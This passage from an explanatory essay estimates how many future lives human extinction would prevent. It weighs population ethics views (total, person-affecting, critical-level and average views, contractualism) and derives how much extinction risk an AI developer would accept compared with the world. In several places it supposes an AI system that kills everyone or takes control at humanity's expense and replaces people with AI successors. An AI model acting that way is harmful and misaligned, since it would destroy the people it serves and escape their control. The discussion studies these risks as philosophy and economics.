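Human-made dangers could make that estimate far too high. Newberry cites estimates of the risk of extinction over the next century that mostly fall between 1 and 20 per cent. He replies that an early extinction can remove at most a million years from the estimate, while a civilisation that learned to control its risks could add hundreds of millions. This is a good reason not to let one dangerous century lower the average much, but only if the danger passes.

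Newberry estimates how many people could live across the solar system by scaling up Earth's population in proportion to the Sun's total power output, which is about two billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. That would support 20 quintillion people at once, or around 10^27 lives over 2.5 billion years. Digital minds could be more numerous still. If each used about as much power as a human brain, 1 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth's surface could run around 140 trillion of them at once. Newberry's largest scenario, with digital minds in every galaxy humanity could affect, has 10^54 lives. His overall expected number of future lives is about 10^30.

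The table divides each total by the 8.3 billion people now alive.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Future lives | Future lives per present life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk of 1 in 1,000 a year | 130 million births a year | 130 billion | 16 |
| Constant risk of 1 in a million a year | 130 million births a year | 130 trillion | 16,000 |
| Sagan | Static population for 10 million years | 500 trillion | 60,000 |
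| Matheny's lifespan | 1.6 million years, with 130 million births a year | 208 trillion | 25,000 |
| Bostrom, Earth only | 1 billion people for 1 billion years | 10^16 | 1.2 million |
| Bostrom, digital minds | Computers throughout the reachable universe | 10^52 | 1.2 × 10^42 |
| Newberry, Earth only | 11 billion lives a century for 1 million years | 10^14 | 12,000 |
| Newberry, solar system | 20 quintillion people for 2.5 billion years | 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
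| Newberry, overall | Average over all scenarios | 10^30 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Newberry, largest scenario | Digital minds in all reachable galaxies | 10^54 | 1.2 × 10^44 |

The Earth-only estimates differ by a factor of about 100, almost entirely because they use different assumptions about how long humanity will last. Including space settlement and digital minds makes the estimates at least 100 billion times larger.

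### What halving the risk would gain

Even if the future is large, some reductions in extinction risk are worth more than others. In *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, Tseng, Chen and Hwang (2025) calculate how many extra years humanity could expect to survive if people halved the yearly risk of extinction from human-made causes between 2026 and 2125, and the risk then returned to its old level.

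If *R* is the yearly risk, the chance that extinction happens in year *i* is (1 − *R*)^(*i* − 1) × *R*. The researchers multiply each year's number by its chance and add up the results over 1.6 million years, the same period Matheny used. They then divide by the total chance of extinction within that time. They repeat the calculation with the risk halved for the first 100 years and take the difference between the two results.

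To choose plausible values of *R*, they convert experts' statements into yearly risks. The astronomer Martin Rees, for example, gave an even chance of disaster by 2100, which works out to about 0.8 per cent a year. The experts' estimates range from about 0.07 to 1.5 per cent a year. Across that range, halving the risk for a century adds 35 to 49 years of expected survival. With a steady population of 8.4 billion, that is 296 billion to 412 billion years of life, or about 4 billion whole lives.

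The gain barely changes with the risk because *R* nearly cancels out. Halving the risk for 100 years lowers the chance of extinction by roughly 50 × *R*, and each extinction avoided adds about 1 ÷ *R* years, so the gain is about 50 years whatever the risk. The philosopher David Thorstad gets the same result in *High risk, low reward*, using a model that treats each century as one step. In his model, halving the risk in one century is worth half a century of human life. The gain in Tseng, Chen and Hwang's model falls to 35 years at the highest risk because humanity may die out before it gets the full benefit of a safer century.

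So the 4 billion lives measure the benefit of a safety effort, not the loss if everyone died. Under the same range of risks, humanity would otherwise last about another 70 to 1,400 years. At 130 million births a year, extinction would prevent 9 billion to 178 billion lives, or 1 to 21 for each person now alive.

The researchers value each year of life gained at the world's average output per person, about $13,000. They give the total as $3,582 trillion to $4,988 trillion in one passage and $1,315 trillion to $1,831 trillion in another. The higher range fits their inputs better, since 35 to 49 years of world output at $117 trillion a year is $4,100 trillion to $5,800 trillion. Spread over the century of effort, the gain equals 35 to 49 per cent of world output each year, rather than the 18.8 to 26.2 per cent they derive from the lower range. They note that a value based on what people pay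 for safety could be twice as high.

Tseng and colleagues change their assumptions one at a time. Shortening the horizon to 370,000, 50,000 or even 10,000 years makes little difference, because at the risks their experts suggest, humanity has less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. How much the effort reduces the risk matters much more, and a 75 per cent cut adds more years than a 50 per cent cut. Continuing the effort for 200 or 400 years also raises the benefit.

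The model becomes unusable if the population grows by even 0.1 per cent a year, because over 1.6 million years it would multiply by a number with about 700 digits. The researchers therefore test only tiny growth rates, such as 1 in a million a year. Discount rates above 0.0001 per cent are also a problem, because they make the benefit negative at some levels of risk.

The formula also gives odd results because it divides by the total chance of extinction, which leaves out every case in which humanity outlives the horizon. Halving a risk of 1 in a billion a year removes almost no risk, yet the formula still gives a gain of about 25 years. The researchers acknowledge that this choice affects their results, especially at low risks. It may also explain why they find that higher natural risks increase the benefit, when extra danger from other sources should reduce it. At the much higher risks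 the experts estimate, humanity nearly always goes extinct within the horizon, so the problem disappears.

### High background risk

Estimates such as Sagan's and Bostrom's assume that humanity survives for the whole period. Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that, to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction below about 7 in 100 million per century. Many people who stress the number of possible future lives put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent.

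Thorstad recalculates several estimates, assuming the same risk in every century. If that risk is 20 per cent, the expected length of the future is (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.2 = 4 centuries. The table gives his results per present life. Its second row uses a scenario from the philosopher William MacAskill.

| Scenario | No risk | 20% per century | 1% per century | 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: 1 billion people for 1 billion years | 1.2 million | 0.5 | 12 | 120 |
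| MacAskill: 10 billion people for 500 million years | 6 million | 5 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Newberry: settled solar system | 1.2 × 10^17 | 5 billion | 120 billion | 1.2 trillion |

The number in the last row stays enormous because Thorstad generously treats the solar system as full from the start. If filling it took 10,000 years at a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity would have about a 1-in-5-billion chance of surviving that long, which would reduce the 5 billion future lives per present life to about one.

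Population growth raises the expected number of future lives much more when the risk of extinction is low. Suppose the second century has twice as many lives as the first, the third has three times as many, and so on. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, this growth raises the expected total from 4 times the first century's lives to 20 times. At 0.1 per cent, it raises the total from about 1,000 times to about a million times.

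People who think humanity is in great danger from other causes should therefore usually expect any one cause of extinction to prevent fewer future lives. But someone who fears a particular AI system and thinks humanity would otherwise be safe can still believe that the system threatens a very long future.

The main reply is that the risk may be high now but fall later. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and traces it to Sagan, who imagined that civilisations on many worlds discover dangerous technologies and then either learn to limit them or perish. If the risk is *r* per century for *N* centuries and a lower *s* afterwards, the expected number of centuries is

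(1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*) × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* + (1 − *r*)^*N* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

Suppose *r* is 20 per cent for three centuries, and *s* is then 1 in 10,000. Humanity has a 51 per cent chance of surviving the first three centuries, and the expression comes to about 5,100 centuries. At 13 billion births per century, that is 67 trillion lives, or about 8,000 for each person now alive. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent, there would be only about 6 future lives for each person now alive. Three centuries of 20 per cent risk therefore only halve the expected number of future lives, provided the risk then falls to 1 in 10,000.

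It is hard to say whether the risk of extinction would fall and stay low. People have already reduced one risk by tracking asteroids, and Parfit thought that spreading through the galaxy could end the others. But Thorstad points out that every later generation would have to keep the risk low, although each would suffer only a tiny fraction of the harm from extinction. Most of that harm would fall on unborn people, just as most of the harm an AI developer risks would fall on bystanders. A generation also has little power to make later ones keep the risk low.

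The reply does not need the fall in risk to be likely. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk is permanently 20 per cent per century, and a 10 per cent chance that it is permanently 1 in 10,000. The expected future is

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9,999 ≈ 1,000 centuries

The average risk is 18 per cent, which would give fewer than five centuries in the formula. Thorstad's low figures therefore depend on being nearly certain that the risk will stay high, as well as on a high best guess. Someone who gives lasting safety even a 1 per cent chance should expect about 100 centuries, or more than 150 future lives for each person alive today.

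### Falling birth rates

The basic calculation also assumes births continue at today's rate. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* puts the world average at about five births per woman in 1950 and a little above two today, and two-thirds of people now live in countries where the average is below two. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think global fertility has probably fallen below the level needed to replace each generation. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they studied 236 countries and found that country-specific trends were pushing fertility down in 219 of them, with none levelling off.

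The population will keep growing for a while, because many people are still young enough to have children. The United Nations expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s (*UN projects world population to peak within this century*, 2024). Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak in 2056, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

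If the decline never stopped, the future would be small even without any catastrophe. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, and only 20 billion to 30 billion more people are ever born. A rough calculation shows why. At today's rate, a generation of 30 years has about 3.9 billion births. If two births per woman would keep the numbers steady, each generation is 1.66 ÷ 2 = 0.83 times the size of the one before, so the total is

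3.9 billion ÷ (1 − 0.83) ≈ 23 billion

That is fewer than three future lives for each person now alive. Geruso and Spears find that even at 1.8 births per woman, only about 30 billion more people would be born.

Groups that have many children might eventually make up most of the population and reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, that children often don't keep their parents' preference for large families, and that the process would take centuries. He is also sceptical that technology will make people want more children. Washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours have made parenthood easier, but fertility has fallen.

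These are good reasons to expect a smaller population over the next century or two. They are much weaker reasons to expect one for thousands of years, since very low fertility is recent and almost any lasting return to replacement fertility would remove the limit. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of 25 billion more lives, and a 10 per cent chance that births recover to 130 million a year and continue for a million years. The average is then about 13 trillion lives, or roughly 1,600 per present life, nearly all from the less likely case. The limit would also not apply to digital minds. Thorstad notes that a digital population programmed to value expansion might grow much closer to its maximum size than a human one.

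### Averages and unlikely futures

The same arithmetic gives far larger numbers once it includes the chance of settling space. Newberry calculates that even a 1-in-a-million chance of settling the solar system adds 10^21 lives to the average, ten million times his estimate for Earth alone. Bostrom similarly argues that if his figure of 10^52 lives has a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than saving a billion lives. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) also uses 10^52 as an example of how many people the future could hold, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*.

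Averages like these depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate well. If one person gives Bostrom's figure a 1 per cent chance and another gives it one in a trillion, their averages differ by a factor of ten billion, though both think such a future unlikely. The second person's average is still 10^40 lives. Some philosophers reject this method because it lets tiny chances of vast gains settle a decision, which they call fanaticism.

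Newberry tries to show that even a sceptic about space settlement and digital minds would expect a vast number of future lives. His sceptic gives settlement of the solar system a 1-in-10,000 chance, rules out settlement beyond it, and expects digital minds to use only a trillionth of humanity's resources. Newberry reports an expected 10^28 lives, but multiplying the 10^27 lives possible in a settled solar system by 1 in 10,000 gives 10^23, and digital minds add only about a thousandth to that. The corrected figure is still over ten trillion lives for each person now alive, but it falls to about 12,000 per person, Newberry's Earth-only estimate, if the sceptic thinks large-scale settlement will never happen.

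How humanity settles space matters almost as much as how likely it is to do so. Thorstad examines a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. If settlers instead spend a thousand years developing each planet before moving on to a star five light-years away, they spread at a two-hundredth of the speed of light. The settled region is then a twentieth as wide at any time and, if stars are evenly spread, contains about one 8,000th as many of them.

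Another objection, the Doomsday Argument, is that probability alone makes vast futures unlikely. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If a person alive today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of all human births, there is an even chance that at least half of all births have already happened, which would leave no more than 100 billion to come, or about 12 for each person now alive. By the same reasoning, the chance that humanity's total will reach 100 trillion is 1 in 1,000.

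Newberry gives three replies to the Doomsday Argument. First, a world with more people also has more chances for any particular person to exist. Philosophers dispute this assumption, but if it is right, it exactly cancels the argument. Second, the argument is at most a starting point, to be revised in light of other evidence, such as evidence about asteroids and technology. Third, the argument doesn't make the average small. A total ten times as large is a tenth as likely, so each tenfold step adds as much to the average as the one before, and with no upper limit the average is infinite.

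## How moral views about future people change the total

Calculating the loss from prevented lives requires a judgment about what a prevented life is worth. Philosophers disagree about this so much that the same number of prevented lives can count as a future loss thousands of times the present loss, no future loss, or even a gain.

To compare the views, suppose extinction would prevent 16,000 future lives for each person now alive, as a background risk of 1 in a million a year implies. Suppose also that a good life has a value of 10 units and that each death today counts as the loss of a whole life, so the present loss is 10 units per person. This overstates the present loss, since most people have already lived part of their lives. If only present deaths count, the loss ratio for a company worth $1 trillion is 83,000.

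### Four ways to count the same lives

On the total view, every good life counts in full, whoever lives it. The future loss for each person now alive is

16,000 × 10 = 160,000 units

or 16,000 times the present loss. This is the basis of the earlier loss ratio of about 1.3 billion. The value of 10 units makes no difference here as long as future lives are as good as present ones. If both were worth 2 units, the future loss would still be 16,000 times the present loss.

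On a strict person-affecting view, the prevented lives count for nothing, because nobody exists for whom their absence is worse:

16,000 × 0 = 0 units

The present loss is then the whole social loss, and the ratio stays at 83,000. In the lecture that the Australian Treasury published, Leigh accepts that the total view has difficulties but finds it hard to believe that additional worthwhile lives have no moral value. He points out that people talk about being good ancestors and dream about their great-great-grandchildren.

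The best-known difficulty is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If more wellbeing is always better, then for any population of excellent lives there is a better one made up of a much larger number of lives that are barely worth living. Critical-level views avoid this by setting a threshold. A new life improves the world only by the amount its wellbeing exceeds the threshold, and a life below it makes the world worse. With a critical level of 5 units, the future loss is

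16,000 × (10 − 5) = 80,000 units

or 8,000 times the present loss. Present deaths still cost 10 units each, because the people who die exist whether or not extinction happens.

The quality of future lives matters much more on this view. If they were worth only 2 units each, the sum would be 16,000 × (2 − 5) = −48,000, so extinction would prevent a harm 4,800 times as large as the present loss. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, gives an example from the economist Robin Hanson, who imagines an economy of computer copies of human minds in which copies that exist for minutes or hours do most of the work. Lives that short would probably fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, so a future full of them would count as a catastrophe.

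On the average view, the better outcome is the one with the higher average wellbeing among everyone who ever lives. About 12 people have lived in the past for each person alive today. Suppose their lives were worth 5 units on average. The average with no future, but without the deaths, would be (12 × 5 + 10) ÷ 13 ≈ 5.4. The deaths lower it by 10 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.8. A long future of good lives would have raised it to almost 10, so the future loss is

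10 − 5.4 = 4.6 units of average wellbeing

or about six times the present loss. A future a thousand times longer would barely change this, because the average cannot rise above 10. If past lives were also worth 10 units, the future loss would be zero. And if past lives were worth 10 but future ones only 8, killing everyone now would leave the average at 9.2 instead of 8, so extinction would count as an improvement despite the deaths. Few people would accept that.

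The average changes again if it includes animals, which account for most of the creatures that have ever been able to feel. Mogensen cites a result by Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas. When the existing population is very large, the average view behaves like a critical-level view with the critical level set at that population's average wellbeing. If wild animals suffer slightly more than they enjoy, and their average is −1, the future loss becomes

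16,000 × (10 − (−1)) = 176,000 units

in the same units as the critical-level sum. That is 17,600 times the present loss, more than on the total view. The average view can therefore support a future loss of six times the present loss or of many thousands, depending on how much animals suffered long before humans existed.

### Whether someone who never exists can lose anything

The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks extinction would be "the worst of all practically possible events". To explain why, he uses a case from Jonathan Glover in which everyone takes a pill that makes their own lives better but leaves them infertile. In Roberts's (2025) version of the case, from *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, the pill raises each living person's wellbeing from 8 to 10 and prevents a great many future lives worth 10 each. Nobody alive is worse off, so McMahan argues that if taking the pill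 is still bad, this must be because of the people who could have had good lives, who he thinks matter for their own sakes.

Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter and that a happy life benefits the person who lives it, but she denies that McMahan's conclusion follows. On what she calls the loss distinction thesis, a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists at some time in that outcome. So a child's misery counts against the world where the child is born, but the happiness a child would have had does not count against a world where that child is never born. Roberts therefore thinks that, other things being equal, extinction makes the world neither better nor worse.

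McMahan replies with the example of a distant planet that people could settle. Most of the settlers' descendants would have good lives, but a smaller number would certainly have miserable ones. If the misery counts against settling the planet and the happiness does not count in favour, settling it seems wrong, which is hard to believe. Roberts answers that settling the planet is permissible because the odds are good for each possible person considered separately. She compares this to a parent taking a risk that will probably help their child greatly but might leave the child much worse off.

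Roberts defends the choice to settle the planet, but she accepts that the outcome is worse if its miserable people exist than if nobody settles it. The loss ratio compares outcomes rather than choices, so her defence of the choice does not change it. If 1 per cent of the 16,000 future lives were miserable, at −10 units each, survival would bring 1,600 units of misery for each person now alive, with no happiness that could count against it. Extinction would then be better than survival, even after subtracting the present deaths. Roberts does not add up losses in this way and prefers principles that consider each person separately, but calculating a ratio from her view requires some way of adding them.

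McMahan admits that he faces a dilemma of his own. If there is only a weak reason to create a happy person, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many people think. If the reason to create one is strong, people ought to have children far more often than most of us would accept. The first problem is less serious because there are so many future lives. Even if a future life counts for only 1 per cent as much as a present one, the future loss is still 160 times the present loss. It would be smaller than the present loss only if each future life counted for less than one 16,000th of a present life.

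Roberts also objects to compromises that give future people a reduced weight. She thinks creating 20 happy children could not make up for letting one existing child's wellbeing fall from 10 to zero. She complains that supporters of a reduced weight tend not to say how many children would be enough. At a weight of 1 per cent, the answer is 100, which is not obviously more acceptable than 20.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2020) considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would disappear, existing people would suffer or die, and they would suffer psychological trauma. She takes a contractualist approach, on which an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Only people who exist at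 some time can reject a principle, so only the last two reasons count. On this view, an AI system that killed everyone would wrong eight billion people, but extinction need not wrong anyone if everyone freely chose not to have children.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that Finneron-Burns relies on a disputable assumption about the moral standing of merely possible people. Even if she is right, a loss ratio of 83,000 does not follow from her view, because contractualists usually compare individuals' complaints instead of adding them together, and so have no total to divide by the developer's loss.

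### Humanity's own value and unfinished projects

Parfit's argument from achievements is one way to count a further loss in extinction without valuing each extra happy life. Frick (2017) offers another in *On the survival of humanity*. He argues that humanity, with its intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, has value in itself and that the right response is to sustain it. Mogensen compares this attitude to caring about the Grand Canyon or a great painting. It would explain why many people want humanity to continue for a long time but have no wish to make the population as large as possible.

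Frick's argument does not depend on whether extinction prevents 16 future lives per person or 16,000, and it does not establish how many individual deaths humanity's survival is worth. Someone who thought humanity's survival was worth half as much as the lives of everyone now alive would get a loss ratio of about 125,000. The one half would be that person's own judgement, because Frick's argument only gives a reason to value humanity's survival above zero.

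It may not guarantee even that. Mogensen shows that people who regard extra happy lives as neutral have trouble adding other values on top. Compare three outcomes:

| Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

If adding a life worth living is neutral, C is not better than A. C is better than B, since it has more total wellbeing and shares it equally. If B were better than A, C would be too, so B is not better than A. Yet B differs from A only by a gain for the first person and the addition of a supposedly neutral life, so the added life has cancelled the first person's gain. In the same way, adding billions of future people might cancel the value of preserving humanity, leaving survival no better than extinction.

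Some philosophers also question whether humanity deserves to be preserved. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Mogensen adds that the case for conserving valuable things could count against preserving a species that drives others to extinction.

Samuel Scheffler, another American philosopher, considers how the prospect of extinction would affect people who are already alive. Much of what they do, such as research, teaching and raising children, has a point only if others live after them. If they knew that extinction was coming, many might lose interest in things that had given their lives value. This loss counts even if the lives of future people don't, but it would be zero if an AI system killed everyone without warning. If people knew a year in advance and that year lost half its value, someone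 with 40 years left would lose half a year, or about 1 per cent of the value of their remaining life. The loss ratio would rise from 83,000 to 84,000.

Unfinished projects are a further reason to avoid extinction. Humanity has not completed a scientific theory of the universe or established lasting peace, and extinction would end both efforts. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested that there might be a duty to finish such important business, but he ultimately treated his wish for humanity to continue as a personal preference. A project gives a reason to survive only until it is finished, which might take 1,000 years rather than a million.

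Some philosophers focus on the value of achievement. Thomas Hurka argues that averaging achievements makes more sense than adding them up, because a weak late period can spoil a great career. Mogensen gives the example of Francis Ford Coppola, whose record as a film-maker might look better if he had stopped after *Apocalypse Now*. If we average achievements, a long and comfortable future with few great ones could make humanity's history worse. Owen Clifton objects, in an abstract posted by Queen's University, that adding up happiness cannot explain why losing a utopia would matter terribly and losing a dystopia would not. A dystopia of 130 trillion lives worth 1 unit each contains more total happiness than a utopia of 10 trillion lives worth 10 each. None of these views includes a numerical estimate, but each can make someone more or less willing to accept estimates based on other views.

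### Suffering and animals

Extinction would prevent suffering as well as happiness. If one future life in ten were as bad as the others were good, the total view would give

14,400 × 10 − 1,600 × 10 = 128,000 units

or 12,800 times the present loss. If suffering mattered nine times as much as happiness of the same intensity, the two would cancel out and only the present loss would remain. A heavier weight would turn extinction into a gain once the prevented suffering outweighed the deaths too.

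The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp thinks there would be so much future suffering that it is not obvious that someone should deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. He uses a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which you judge an outcome by imagining that you have to live through all the experiences in it. Crisp says he would not be eager to live through every pleasure and pain that would ever occur if humanity survived. His reaction may come partly from how vividly people imagine agony, but he is right that most discussions of extinction concentrate on the good things that would be lost.

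The opposing argument relies on most future lives being beyond Earth. According to *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, nearly all the value or disvalue of a future with humanity comes from scenarios in which people or their descendants settle space. Today's balance of happiness and misery on Earth would then be weak evidence of how good that future would be, since people able to settle other solar systems might also be able to remove most causes of suffering, or might equally create new ones.

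In one survey Mogensen cites, 83.6 per cent of respondents around the world called themselves very happy or quite happy, though people may exaggerate. He also cites the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who suggests that many people's lives may be only barely worth living. If future lives were the same, this would not change the ratio of future to present loss on the total view, but with a positive critical level it could make the future count as bad. In *Who Cares?* (2021), Tännsjö asks why states took drastic measures against Covid-19 but not against global heating. His main explanation is that each state protects its own population, while no world government takes responsibility for humanity's common future. So no institution has the job of making a developer take the value of the future into account, whatever that value is.

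Animals could change the total more than people do. The United States raised nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007, about 30 for each American, or 2,400 per person over an 80-year life. Those chickens would cancel out a good human life worth 10 units if each of their lives were worth about −0.004 units. Writers on animal welfare disagree about whether the birds' lives are that bad. Some call them the most wretched farm animals, while the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk note that they have plenty of food and water and that only about 5 per cent die before slaughter. A philosopher can also reject this calculation by holding that the best human lives contain goods that no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh.

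Leigh estimates that there are between 1,000 and 100,000 sentient wild vertebrates for each human. Populations of land vertebrates have fallen by an average of 28 per cent in 40 years, largely because of people. This decline counts against human survival if those animals had lives worth living, and in its favour if they mostly suffered. Leigh also cites the philosopher Gary O'Brien's argument that future humans might do much more to relieve wild animals' suffering. Even someone who is sure how to weigh animals against people therefore can't be sure whether human survival is good or bad for wild animals overall.

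The cause of extinction also matters because it affects whether wild animals survive. Mogensen notes that an engineered human disease would probably spare most other species. An AI system that covered the Earth with factories and power stations might leave no animals alive.

### Whether AI systems could replace the human future

An AI system that killed everyone might survive, copy itself and spread, whereas in most accounts of extinction nobody is left afterwards. The AI or its successors might have lives of value. Whether the future would then be lost or merely taken over by others depends partly on what people want to preserve.

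Some philosophers define humanity broadly enough to include AI successors. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in a 2021 paper on the importance of the far future, use "human" for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they belong to another species or are not biological. Bostrom wrote in 2013 of the possible extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life". If AI systems met these conditions, a takeover that killed all eight billion people alive would not count as human extinction in either sense. These definitions do not commit any of the three to welcoming a takeover, since those people would still die. But the definitions fit the total view, on which a happy life counts equally whether it runs on neurons or on chips.

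In *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (December 2025), Tseng, Chen and Hwang take the opposite position and explicitly give no weight to the welfare of any species that comes after humans. They acknowledge that some researchers disagree, but their only argument is that the literature gives such species virtually no weight. The broad definitions above show that the literature is more divided than they suggest. A better argument comes from the view that humanity is valuable in itself. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that exist, even when something better could replace them. Someone with this bias would not burn a painting in exchange for a better one, and someone who values humanity in this way would not accept AI systems as a substitute for it.

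Mogensen suggests a position between these two. He thinks it may not matter whether future beings resemble us, provided they became different for the right reasons. If people gradually chose to change themselves, and their values improved as they did, they could have successors they would endorse. An AI system that gained control at humanity's expense would not meet that condition, however happy it was. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns doubts that most people think of humanity as just the set of living humans. She compares humanity to a corporate body that is separate from its members, which leaves open what could count as its continuation.

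On the total view, if AI successors had lives worth nine-tenths as much in total as the human future they replaced, the future loss would fall from 16,000 to 1,600 times the present loss. If their lives were worth even 0.01 per cent more than that future, the gain would be 1.6 times the present loss, which would outweigh the deaths of everyone alive. Many people would see this as a reason to doubt the total view.

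Nobody knows whether AI successors would have experiences. Many philosophers think that only beings able to feel pleasure or pain matter morally, though some think consciousness or preferences might be enough. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that the successors' lives would fully replace the lost value, the expected future loss is still 14,400 times the present loss. Digital minds could be easy to copy, so their total value might be very large. A 1 per cent chance that they would have 1,000 times the value of the human future is worth ten human futures in expectation, but a 1 per cent chance of suffering on the same scale would cancel that gain. On a person-affecting view, none of this affects the loss, which consists of the deaths.

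### Dividing belief between views

Few people are certain of any of these views. One response is to average them, weighting each by one's credence, meaning the degree of belief one has in it. Suppose someone gives the total view a credence of 10 per cent and a strict person-affecting view 90 per cent. The expected future loss is

0.1 × 16,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 1,600

times the present loss, and the loss ratio is about 130 million. This person is nearly sure that future lives add nothing, yet almost all of their estimate comes from future lives. Even with a credence of 0.1 per cent in the total view, the future loss would be 16 times the present loss.

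Critics object first that different moral theories may have no common unit. The example avoids this by assuming that a present death is equally bad on both views. That approach doesn't work for comparing the total view with the average view, because one measures a sum of wellbeing and the other an average over everyone who ever lives. Greaves and Toby Ord argue that as the existing population grows, adding one person changes the average less and less but changes the total by the same amount, so the total view eventually dominates whatever the exchange rate between the two views. Mogensen replies that this works only if the exchange rate does not depend on population size.

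For theories that cannot otherwise be compared, MacAskill and colleagues propose another method: rescaling them so that each has equal influence on the decision. The choice of method can reverse the result. For example, a precaution might cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 but impose on everyone a loss equivalent to one thousandth of a life. On the person-affecting view, the loss is ten times the benefit, while on the total view the benefit is about 1,600 times the loss. Simple averaging with 10 per cent credence in the total view favours the precaution. If the theories are instead rescaled so that the choice is equally important on each, the precaution is not worth taking, because the person-affecting view has the other 90 per cent of the credence.

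Averaging also lets the theory with the largest numbers determine the result. With Newberry's overall estimate of 1.2 × 10^20 future lives per present life, a credence of one in a billion in the total view would make the future loss 120 billion times the present loss. Roberts worries that this reasoning could permit, or even require, making life much worse for everyone who will ever exist in return for a tiny chance that humanity survives forever.

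Some of the views that people average may count against survival. If someone gave 10 per cent of their belief to the total view and 10 per cent to a view on which the future was as bad as the total view says it is good, the two would cancel and leave only the present loss. Mogensen thinks the less extreme disagreements tend to make the average more pessimistic. For example, many philosophers think inequality is bad in itself and hardly any think it is good, so averaging counts it against having more people. Splitting one's belief equally between the total view and a critical level of 5 is roughly the same as accepting a critical level of 2.5, which reduces the future loss in the example from 16,000 to 12,000 times the present loss.

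The table assumes 16,000 future lives per present life throughout and values each life at $10 million. Future lives are worth 10 units unless the row gives another value.

| View | Future loss as a multiple of the present loss | Loss ratio for a $1 trillion company | Loss ratio for one decision-maker's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict person-affecting view | 0 | 83,000 | 8.3 billion |
| Average view, humans only, past lives worth 10 | 0 | 83,000 | 8.3 billion |
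| Average view, humans only, past lives worth 5 | 6 | 580,000 | 58 billion |
| Future lives count for 1% as much as present ones | 160 | 13 million | 1.3 trillion |
| 10% credence in the total view, 90% in the person-affecting view | 1,600 | 130 million | 13 trillion |
| Total view, AI successors replace nine-tenths of the value | 1,600 | 130 million | 13 trillion |
| Critical level of 5 | 8,000 | 660 million | 66 trillion |
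| Total view, one future life in ten is as bad as the rest are good | 12,800 | 1.1 billion | 110 trillion |
| Total view | 16,000 | 1.3 billion | 130 trillion |
| Average view including animals, whose average is −1 | 17,600 | 1.5 billion | 150 trillion |
| Critical level of 5, future lives worth 2 | −4,800 | Negative: extinction counts as a gain | Negative |
| Humanity valuable in itself, or unfinished projects | No figure | 83,000 plus an unknown amount | 8.3 billion plus an unknown amount |
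| Contractualism | No total | None | None |

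## How much extinction risk a developer would accept

The risk a developer would run depends on what it stands to gain as well as on what it would lose. Suppose a project brings a gain *B* if humanity survives and a loss *L* if it does not, both compared with not going ahead. If the probability of extinction is *p*, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss as long as

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*

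Solving for *p* gives the break-even risk:

*p* = *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

A decision-maker who could gain as much as they could lose breaks even at a 50 per cent risk of losing. If the loss is 99 times the gain, they break even at a 1 per cent risk.

### The developer's limit and the world's

Let *b* be the developer's gain and *D* the private loss, and let *B* and *T* be the world's gain and loss. When the losses are far larger than the gains, the two limits are close to *b* ÷ *D* and *B* ÷ *T*. The developer's limit is then higher than the world's by a factor of

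(*b* ÷ *D*) ÷ (*B* ÷ *T*) = (*T* ÷ *D*) ÷ (*B* ÷ *b*)

This is the loss ratio divided by the matching ratio of gains. When the two ratios are equal, the factor is 1.

The American economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2.2 per cent of the value they create. Most of the rest goes to customers, through lower prices and better products. If an AI developer keeps the same share, the world gains about 45 times as much as the developer. With a loss ratio of 10,000, the developer's limit is too high by a factor of

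10,000 × 0.022 = 220

For example, suppose extinction would cost the developer $1 trillion and the world $10 quadrillion, and the project would earn the developer $10 billion. The world's gain is then about $455 billion. The developer breaks even at an extinction risk of about 1 per cent, and the world at about 1 in 22,000.

The next table applies the same rule to the present-deaths ratios. The last row is for a person who owns 1 per cent of the company and so receives 1 per cent of its 2.2 per cent.

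| Whose loss and gain | Loss ratio | Share of the world's gain | Developer's limit is too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion company, lives scaled to world income | 13,000 | 2.2% | 290 times |
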